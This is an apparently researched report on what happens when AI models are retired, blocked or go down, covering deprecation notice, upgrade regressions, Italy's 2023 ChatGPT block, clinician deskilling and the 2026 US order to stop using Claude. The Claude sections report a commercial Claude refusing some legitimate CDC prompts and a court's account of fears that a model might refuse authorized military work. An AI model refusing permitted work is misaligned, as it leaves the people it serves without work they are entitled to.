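Lengthening the notice from about two months to six lowered the late share by only five points. Most of the decline comes from the Assistants API, an unusual case. It was a set of tools for building assistants, so leaving it meant rewriting part of the application instead of changing a model name, and developers had to plan ahead. They also had more than a year's warning in practice, because OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it would close the product in 2026.

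Comparing whole retirements instead of individual commits also gives a weaker result. Across 13 retirements, the rank correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53 (p = 0.06), just short of the usual threshold for significance. Nearly all the short notices came from Anthropic and the long ones from OpenAI, so differences between the two companies' customers could explain part of the pattern.

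A shutdown deadline may need to be firm as well as distant, judging by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google published an "earliest" shutdown date when it released the model, later set a date of March 31, 2026, and then postponed it to June 1. Developers moved off the model at a steady rate of about 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush before either date and no surge in repairs afterwards. After three of Anthropic's shutdowns, by contrast, weekly fixes rose to 25 times their earlier level. Kim can't tell whether Google switched the model off gradually or these projects depended on it less.

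A year's notice, which the app platform Parse also gave its customers, may well keep many companies from moving late. There is little evidence that six months' notice works much better than two. Longer notice still helps a company that plans to use the time, because careful testing can take months.

### Better on average, worse on some tasks

Providers recommend newer models partly because they score better on tests. But a customer cares about particular tasks, and a model's average score can rise while its performance on some of those tasks gets worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often this happens in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions from public tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, repeating each question 50 times. The repetition matters because a model can answer the same question correctly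 once and wrongly the next time.

Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the results between models, this rule never flagged a change. The table shows the two consecutive upgrades.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
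|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In the third row, the average rose by about two points because 34 of the 300 prompts improved and 25 got worse. A company whose product relied on prompts like those 25 would have been worse off after the upgrade. Wherever the average improved, including in a direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, between 4.4% and 8.3% of prompts got reliably worse.

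Some of the losses came from formatting. On the instructions test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking ignored small differences in format. A program that expects one exact format would reject some answers that might seem no worse to a human reader.

These percentages probably overstate the change in an ordinary product. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, because questions that every model always gets right can't show a difference. They also kept the prompts fixed, whereas a careful developer would adjust them.

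*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how two model retirements affected Tursio, a company that turns plain-language questions into database searches. Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI retired with a year's notice. It moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then retired with three months' notice, and settled on GPT-4.1. With the original prompts, the product passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1.

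A few failures in a hundred can matter in a product that businesses use to look up their own figures. Both newer models misread a column named "TIMES_LATE" as a date or time. GPT-4.1 often did not sort by date when a user asked how something had changed "over time". It also followed instructions more literally than GPT-4-32k, so Tursio's developers had to spell out what the older model had inferred, and their prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

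The new prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. The first migration took a couple of months, but the procedure Tursio developed cut later ones to a couple of weeks. The perfect scores overstate how well both models work, because the company tuned its prompts until each model passed, and real users ask questions that no test includes. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down in January 2027, so if Tursio still uses it, the company will have to migrate again.

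A forced migration can also improve a product. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handled 5.3 million chats a month. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) compared eleven possible replacements. They rejected two for failing to keep to the required format, three for not being clearly more accurate than the old model, and one for being too slow.

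Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open model, for most of the work. Casey and colleagues estimated that it answered about 10 percentage points more of the company's own questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku did (90% interval 4 to 16). It was also cheaper and replied in a little over half the time. Verint moved the requests that involved files to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Unlike Tursio, Verint hardly needed to change its prompt. Casey and colleagues tested several rewritten versions on Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better than the original. The task may explain the difference, since answering from supplied documents requires less inference from the model than building a database search. Verint's evidence is also limited to 51 of its own questions and 200 from a public test, all in English.

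Both companies could find these differences because they had a set of tests and people to read the results. Only 4.5% of the commits in Kim's data mention tests of this kind, though some developers may have tested without saying so. Most seem to have changed the model name and checked only that the new model returned answers.

### Codex and research that nobody can repeat

OpenAI's schedule shows a much more abrupt retirement in 2023, when the company announced on March 20 that it would shut down Codex, its early family of models for writing code, on March 23. Three days is too short to finish a running experiment, let alone repeat one. The schedule now lists GPT-4o as the replacement, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until fourteen months after that shutdown date.

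The schedule lists the main Codex model, code-davinci-002, again among models that shut down in January 2024, so some people probably kept access until then. After that, nobody outside OpenAI could rerun a published Codex experiment to check it. If a later model gives a different result, the original finding may have been wrong, or the models may differ.

Researchers can reduce the damage by saving what a model wrote. Xu and Wu published all 135,000 answers from their study, so that others can check the scoring without access to the models, although they would still need access to ask new questions.

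### The shutdown of October 23, 2026

OpenAI announced on April 22, 2026 that it would shut down a group of older models six months later, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4, and o1 with some of its smaller successors. Kim describes this as the largest such notice so far. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted eleven standard models and six fine-tuned ones. OpenAI said it aimed to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model.

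The shutdown went ahead on schedule. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), published in a Brazilian technology magazine on October 27, reported that OpenAI had switched the models off and that applications still calling them needed updating. The article mentions no widespread failures, but it appeared four days after the shutdown, and in Kim's data fewer than one in ten late fixes arrived within a week.

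A retirement on this scale could break thousands of applications without looking like a mass outage. OpenAI's servers were working as intended, and each owner would have seen at most a fault in their own product. Kim finished collecting data before the shutdown, so the study can't show how many applications failed. If developers behaved as they did after OpenAI's earlier retirements with six months' notice, about four in five moves will be late, and perhaps a third of those will have happened by early December, six weeks after the shutdown.

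Owners of fine-tuned models had a harder time. Digital Matters warned that OpenAI's schedule still said fine-tuned models were "not affected" in some places. Those statements came from 2023 and 2024 announcements, but a developer checking the page could easily have believed them. OpenAI has since stated that fine-tuned models shut down with their base models.

In August, OpenAI recommended that owners of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano retrain on GPT-5.4 nano. On October 1, three weeks before the old model shut down, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.4 nano on April 1, 2027. A customer who followed this advice would therefore lose the new model less than six months after the old one. OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs on January 6, so customers have until then to train another replacement on its platform.

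## Losing AI help at work: Italy's 2023 ChatGPT block and later studies

A company that loses a model can usually switch to another one. People in Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023, when there were fewer good alternatives than there are now. Studies of the block disagree about whether people got less done. Later evidence comes from ten volunteers who gave up AI for four days and from many hours of AI service outages.

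### The order and the block

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after finding a fault that had let some users see other people's chat history and personal information. OpenAI fixed the fault, but Italy's data protection authority, which had acted against Replika in February, opened a case. On March 30, the authority ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of the data of people in Italy (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. The authority also said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models.

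OpenAI responded on March 31 by blocking connections from Italian internet addresses. Users had no warning and did not know when access would return. OpenAI restored it on April 28, after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and letting users object to the company training models on their data.

The suspension therefore won users some protection, though none of the studies below tries to estimate the value of that protection. Jeremy Bertomeu complained that the authority had acted "without any consultation of affected parties" (Savat, 2023, *A cautionary tale*). He has a point about the speed, because OpenAI had already repaired the leak and the training data had been in use for months. A few weeks' notice would probably have done little extra harm.

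ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and GPT-4 had been out for less than three weeks. In one test from that period, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. Few companies had had time to build their work around ChatGPT, so the losses in Italy are a poor guide to how much harm a similar block would do in 2026.

### Did programmers produce less?

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ChatGPT block.

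That figure covers only releases, which are packaged versions of a program for other people to download, and only users who listed an employer or other organization on their profile. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 2.2). Over the next three working days, the drop was no longer distinguishable from zero. These users' total activity did not fall detectably, and users who listed no organization showed no effect.

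Many Italians looked for a way round the block. One option was a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than they would have been without the block, according to an estimate based on other EU countries. Use of "bridges", hard-to-detect entry points to the anonymity network Tor, was about 9% higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers published less because they were busy setting up these tools.

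A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. They found no overall change in whether people produced anything on a given day. However, Italians' chance of closing an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%.

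Less experienced users (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, compared with an average of 23%, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. They may have lost more time to ChatGPT's errors than its correct answers saved them, or ChatGPT may just have distracted them.

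Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four afterwards. They measured output as the total of new projects, saved code changes and pull requests. The table shows how output in Italy changed from its level before the block, compared with the change among similar users in the other two countries. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

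| Users | During the block | 95% interval | After access returned | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −6.4% | −10% to −2% | −0.7% | −6% to +5% |
| Newest quarter of accounts | −15.2% | −22% to −8% | −8.5% | −17% to +1% |
| Middle half | −5.0% | −11% to +1% | −0.9% | −8% to +7% |
| Oldest quarter | +0.4% | −8% to +9% | +7.1% | −4% to +19% |

Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block, though this result is only weakly statistically significant. If it is right, some people lost help with learning as well as with their work.

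### Why the results differ

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how long each study ran. Software takes weeks to design, write and test, so a study that ends after four days could miss most of the damage. But their own weekly estimates don't fit this explanation well, because the biggest drop came in the first week of the block, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found none. Compared with the week before the block, output was 8% lower in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth.

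The choice of outcome probably matters more. If a programmer saves three changes in a day instead of five, *Beyond Code* counts a 40% drop in output. The main analysis in the 2024 paper shows no change, because it records only whether someone produced anything that day. The choice of outcome can't be the whole explanation either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions.

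The two studies also define beginners differently. The 2024 paper counts users whose accounts date from 2017 onwards, about half of its sample, and many of them would have had years of practice by 2023. *Beyond Code* uses the newest quarter, which should include more real novices, who may have had little to rely on without ChatGPT.

The 6.4% figure may also be a little too high. In the two months before the block, Italian output was already falling relative to the other countries, though the decline was not statistically significant. If we compare the block only with the four weeks before it, the weekly estimates imply a drop of about 4%.

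People getting round the block would bias the results in the other direction. Bonabi and colleagues got similar results from the first week alone and concluded that VPNs made little difference, since few people would have adopted one so soon. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that more people did. Many employers forbid VPNs on office computers, so freelancers probably found it easier to get round the block than bank staff did.

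The studies disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use during the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates after the block, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, kept working in Italy. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. The smaller drop could mean that some people switched to Copilot, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

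Italian programmers probably produced a few per cent less public output for a month. It is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

### Share prices and financial analysts

The largest estimate of the block's cost comes from the stock market. Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies in industries where ChatGPT could do much of the staff's work with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The Italian companies' shares did about 9% worse during the block, with the largest effect on small and new firms. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

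A 9% fall is far too large to represent a month of lost work. If a company's shares cost 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would justify a fall of about 0.6%. The shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Investors may have feared stricter regulation of AI in Italy, as the study suggests, or something else may have hurt these firms that spring.

A later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is more convincing because it compares financial analysts covering the same company. During the block, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than their foreign counterparts. The decline was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. Forecasts also became less accurate. This is good evidence that some professionals already relied on ChatGPT four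 months after its release, although losing a few forecasts is a modest harm.

### Four days without language models

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people cope when their tools disappear, which output data can't show. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, they asked frequent users in South Korea to give up all language models for four working days in a row. They analysed ten people, after excluding an eleventh who did not follow the rules. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. Each received about $48. Participants filled in a diary when they felt the urge to use a model, and gave an interview of about an hour at the end.

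Many participants postponed work or dropped it. One said she had been "putting things off" until the study was over. Another said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Some also accepted lower standards. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided they did not have to be perfect.

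Participants were reluctant to ask colleagues instead. One feared being called a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions that are easy to look up. But some who did ask found people more helpful than the models.

Participants also described benefits. They understood their work better when they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and felt more strongly that the result was their own. With time for fewer tasks, several considered which ones mattered to their profession. One researcher concluded that learning to code without AI was not worth her time.

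The study can show that these reactions occur, but not how common they are, because Oh and colleagues deliberately recruited heavy users who scored as dependent. It also suggests what a larger study should measure. Nobody graded the participants' work, so "lower standards" and "clarity" are the participants' own judgements. We can learn little from the number of diary entries, since the average was exactly the required minimum of five a day. Unlike users in a real suspension, participants knew when the models would come back, so it made sense for them to wait.

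### Outages as natural experiments

Outages remove access without warning, and they happen often enough for researchers to average over many cases. Unlike in a withdrawal, the provider is trying to restore the service.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares declined during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just published news. They studied eight outages during trading hours in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that the decline began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest news, not to place orders.

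The size of the decline is less clear. Chong puts it at roughly 10%, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an article from the same university about the same study, puts it at roughly 6%. In a separate analysis, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He found that private investors traded 5.6% less during outages. Trading less did not necessarily hurt these investors, since some may have avoided a bad purchase.

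The best recent evidence is about people who write automated cryptocurrency trading programs. In *AIDA*, Wenbin Wu (2026) built a register of AI outages and counted 709 that affected developers between January 2025 and October 2026, each lasting from one hour to a day. At least one of the 17 model providers was having such an outage about 14% of the time. On Ethereum, a public blockchain, anyone can see when traders release a new program and when their existing programs trade. The table shows how many traders released a new program around an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with the usual number.

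| Day | Change in operators releasing a program | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | −33% | −51% to −8% |
| One day later | −18% | −43% to +17% |
| Two days later | −34% | −49% to −14% |
| Three days later | +23% | −10% to +69% |

Over all four days, releases were about 15% lower, but the interval for that estimate includes zero under one of the two methods used to calculate it. So some of the work was only delayed, and it is uncertain how much was never done. The evidence is weaker on a second blockchain, Base. Fewer operators released programs there two days after an outage, but releases did not fall when Wu looked at outages at all 17 providers together.

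The traders' existing programs kept running. These programs make decisions in thousandths of a second, too fast to call a language model, so their owners needed AI only to write them. A firm that uses AI only to build its software can therefore lose access for a day and still deliver, though late. If the software itself calls the model, the firm can't deliver anything that day.

People can also keep some of what they learned with AI. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which found that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working faster during outages. This may not hold for harder skills, such as a clinician's ability to spot disease unaided.

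### When the substitutes fail too

Cheng told Lee that the fear of one AI tool's outage shutting down the market was "unwarranted because competing tools are available". Hua's study of the Fable 5 suspension supports this, because programmers switched to Opus 4.8 and merged about as much work as before. The crypto traders also had competing tools available, but they released fewer programs. Switching takes effort, and someone who expects the service back by evening may prefer to wait. A substitute therefore helps more in a 19-day suspension than in an eight-hour outage, unless the user has already set it up.

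Competing tools can also fail together. In November 2025, a fault at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. When providers gave a cause for outages affecting developers, Wu traced 27% of those outages to the providers' cloud companies and 19% to excess demand. These shares are uncertain because 95% of providers' status reports give no cause. A fallback from a second provider may be useless if both providers run on the same cloud, or if everyone else switches to it at the same time. A model run on a company's own computers avoids both problems, as does a manual procedure that staff have practised.

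No study has measured what happens when a whole workforce loses every AI tool. Italy blocked only ChatGPT, when people had barely begun to rely on it. Losing one chatbot would probably matter less now because users have more good alternatives, but losing all of them would matter more, particularly to people like the student who had never finished a coding assignment without one.

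## Safety-critical uses: clinics and the US government

The students and traders who lost their AI tools for a few days could put work off or accept a lower standard, but a doctor looking for early signs of cancer can't safely do either. When a model that is part of a safety procedure is withdrawn, somebody still has to do the work, and that can be harder than it was before the model was introduced. Staff may be out of practice, and a replacement may need testing or official approval before anyone can use it.

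An organization may also no longer have the staff to carry out its manual fallback. Suppose a hospital used to have two pharmacists check every prescription, then gave the second check to a model. If the provider withdraws the model, the hospital still has its written procedure for a second check, but it may not have had a second pharmacist for years.

There is no well-documented case so far of a patient coming to harm, or a military operation failing, because an AI model was withdrawn. The best evidence on what could go wrong comes from doctors who worked without their usual AI, a crash of ordinary hospital software, and the US government's attempt in 2026 to stop using Claude.

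### Do doctors lose skill?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas they find, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor works.

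Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported that doctors who had become used to AI help during colonoscopies did worse without it. Four Polish clinics introduced the AI in late 2021, and it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, while doctors got used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

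Adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the whole drop, these doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand when working without AI.

But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme around the same time, on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the clinics introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers could only partly adjust for this because the reason for the examination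 was unknown in 37% of cases.

The results with AI make these explanations more plausible. In the months after AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used it, compared with 28.4% of examinations before its introduction. The difference may be chance. If it is real, either the AI made doctors so careless that they did worse even while using it, or the patients and the workload had changed. The second explanation seems simpler.

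The extra misses, if there were any, may not have included many of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063), though these growths are too rare for the study to detect a small change.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The doctors in that study had not lost their AI, since they still used it on other days. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a real withdrawal. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a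 measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

| Doctors | What they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | Adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before having it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can rule out a very large loss but not a moderate one.

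The study could also have missed a loss of skill for other reasons. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced ones clearly benefited, but their last-phase examinations took place on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Each phase also lasted months, so a bad first week would hardly show in the average.

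Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may reflect a temporary effect that fades once doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the study reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better than those who had trained without it, but the study had only six doctors.

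A clinic that loses this kind of AI should therefore expect to lose its help, which in Norway let less experienced doctors find polyps in about eight more patients per hundred. It is much less certain whether the clinic's doctors would also be worse than they were before they had AI. All of this evidence is about one visual task that doctors had done without AI for years, so it doesn't cover doctors who have only ever worked with AI and have no earlier skill to fall back on.

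### When hospital software disappears

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including many in hospitals. The outage provides some of the best evidence on how a sudden loss of software affects patient services, although it was not an AI withdrawal. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, about a third, based on scans of their internet-facing systems. Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 dealt directly with patients, including health record access and fetal monitoring. More than half of the services were back within six hours.

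These scans can show that a service stopped responding, but not whether anyone was hurt. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed their findings with the hospitals. Microsoft's cloud also had a separate fault around the same time, which could account for some of the disruption. Losing an AI model would usually affect fewer services, because records and monitors would keep running. But the loss could last much longer, since a hospital can restart a crashed computer but not a model that the provider has retired.

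In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital deliberately deactivated a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising false alarms (Finlayson et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). Leaving it on would have distracted nurses from patients who needed them, so a fast withdrawal was probably right.

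Vendors also close products. On June 30, 2025, Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot, which about 1.5 million people had used. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements. Neither the Michigan account nor the reporting on Woebot measured what happened to patients afterwards.

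### The order to stop using Claude

The largest attempt to remove a model from safety-critical work began on February 27, 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first advanced AI model approved for classified government networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

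The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the sequence of events. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the last two restrictions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

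Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude without a phase-out. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, suspended its version on March 3. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's models. On March 2, while the health department was disabling Claude, it was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which should ideally happen before a withdrawal.

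Little public information exists on which military systems relied on Claude. A court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) mentions only "various military operations". The Pentagon's terms of use allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. In April, Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the military was using Claude in the conflict with Iran. An immediate cut-off would have removed the model during that conflict, which may be why the Pentagon got six months to phase it out.

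### Was Claude a danger to the military?

The government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning that an adversary might use its products to sabotage national security systems. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time for exceptions to its restrictions, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation.

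Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a more general version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. If a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a model that the military depends on, commanders can't be sure what the model will do when they need it. This is a reasonable worry about any critical supplier, and it is a good reason to choose a different supplier.

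Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision, and that existing laws were not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. He also told officials that the company did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

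Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found that the fear of a remote shutdown had no basis. The Pentagon's copies of Claude differ from the hosted models that most customers use, because Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down after delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but said it feared that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgements into a future model before delivering it. Lin concluded that officials had acted mainly to punish the company for criticizing them in public.

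Two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took the fear more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon tests models before using them, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, so the possibility is hard to exclude, for Claude or for other companies' models. The government's conduct suggests that it did not see Claude as an urgent danger. Hegseth had threatened to use a law for goods essential to national defence to force Anthropic to keep supplying the model. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Agencies including the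 National Security Agency began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in the spring, before the unrelated suspension of Mythos 5 in June.

If the danger was not urgent, the Pentagon had time for a long transition, and six months was reasonable. The immediate cut-offs at civilian agencies are much harder to justify, because Michael's memo was about military systems and described no danger from using Claude at the Office of Personnel Management.

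### Approving and paying for a replacement

An ordinary company can change models by editing a line of code, but a government agency may need permission first. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support top-secret projects. Claude needed separate security authorizations for sensitive but unclassified work.

Each new model then needs its own approval, even when one Claude model replaces another. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security and give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. A rival that already has clearance could skip the vetting but not the testing. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the ban, but signing a contract is much quicker than getting a model approved for every system that used the old one.

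A replacement can also pass general tests and still fail at an agency's particular work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service for the agency. A public health laboratory has good reasons to ask questions about dangerous germs that a model built for the public may be right to refuse from a stranger.

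Clinics may find some tools easier to replace. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison of polyp-detection systems from different makers that found only minor differences. Even so, a clinic that switched would have to check that the new system works with its cameras and train its staff to use it.

Officials have not published an estimate of what replacing Claude would cost. Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and promised a "seamless transition". But trade associations for government contractors, which supported Anthropic's case, told the court of "workflows thrown into disarray" and companies having to re-engineer products that contained Claude. They gave no total cost either. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to keep serving a contract with the FDA. The large sums in the court papers come from Anthropic, which expected to lose billions of dollars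 in 2026 revenue if the full ban stood.

### How much of the ban took effect

Lin blocked the ban on March 26, four weeks after it began. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law that her ruling did not cover. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that second designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military AI during a war. According to MeriTalk, this left Anthropic excluded from defence contracts but able to keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

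The courts are still divided. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Michael responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation 2–1.

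On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse noted that the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude, and civilian agencies can use it.

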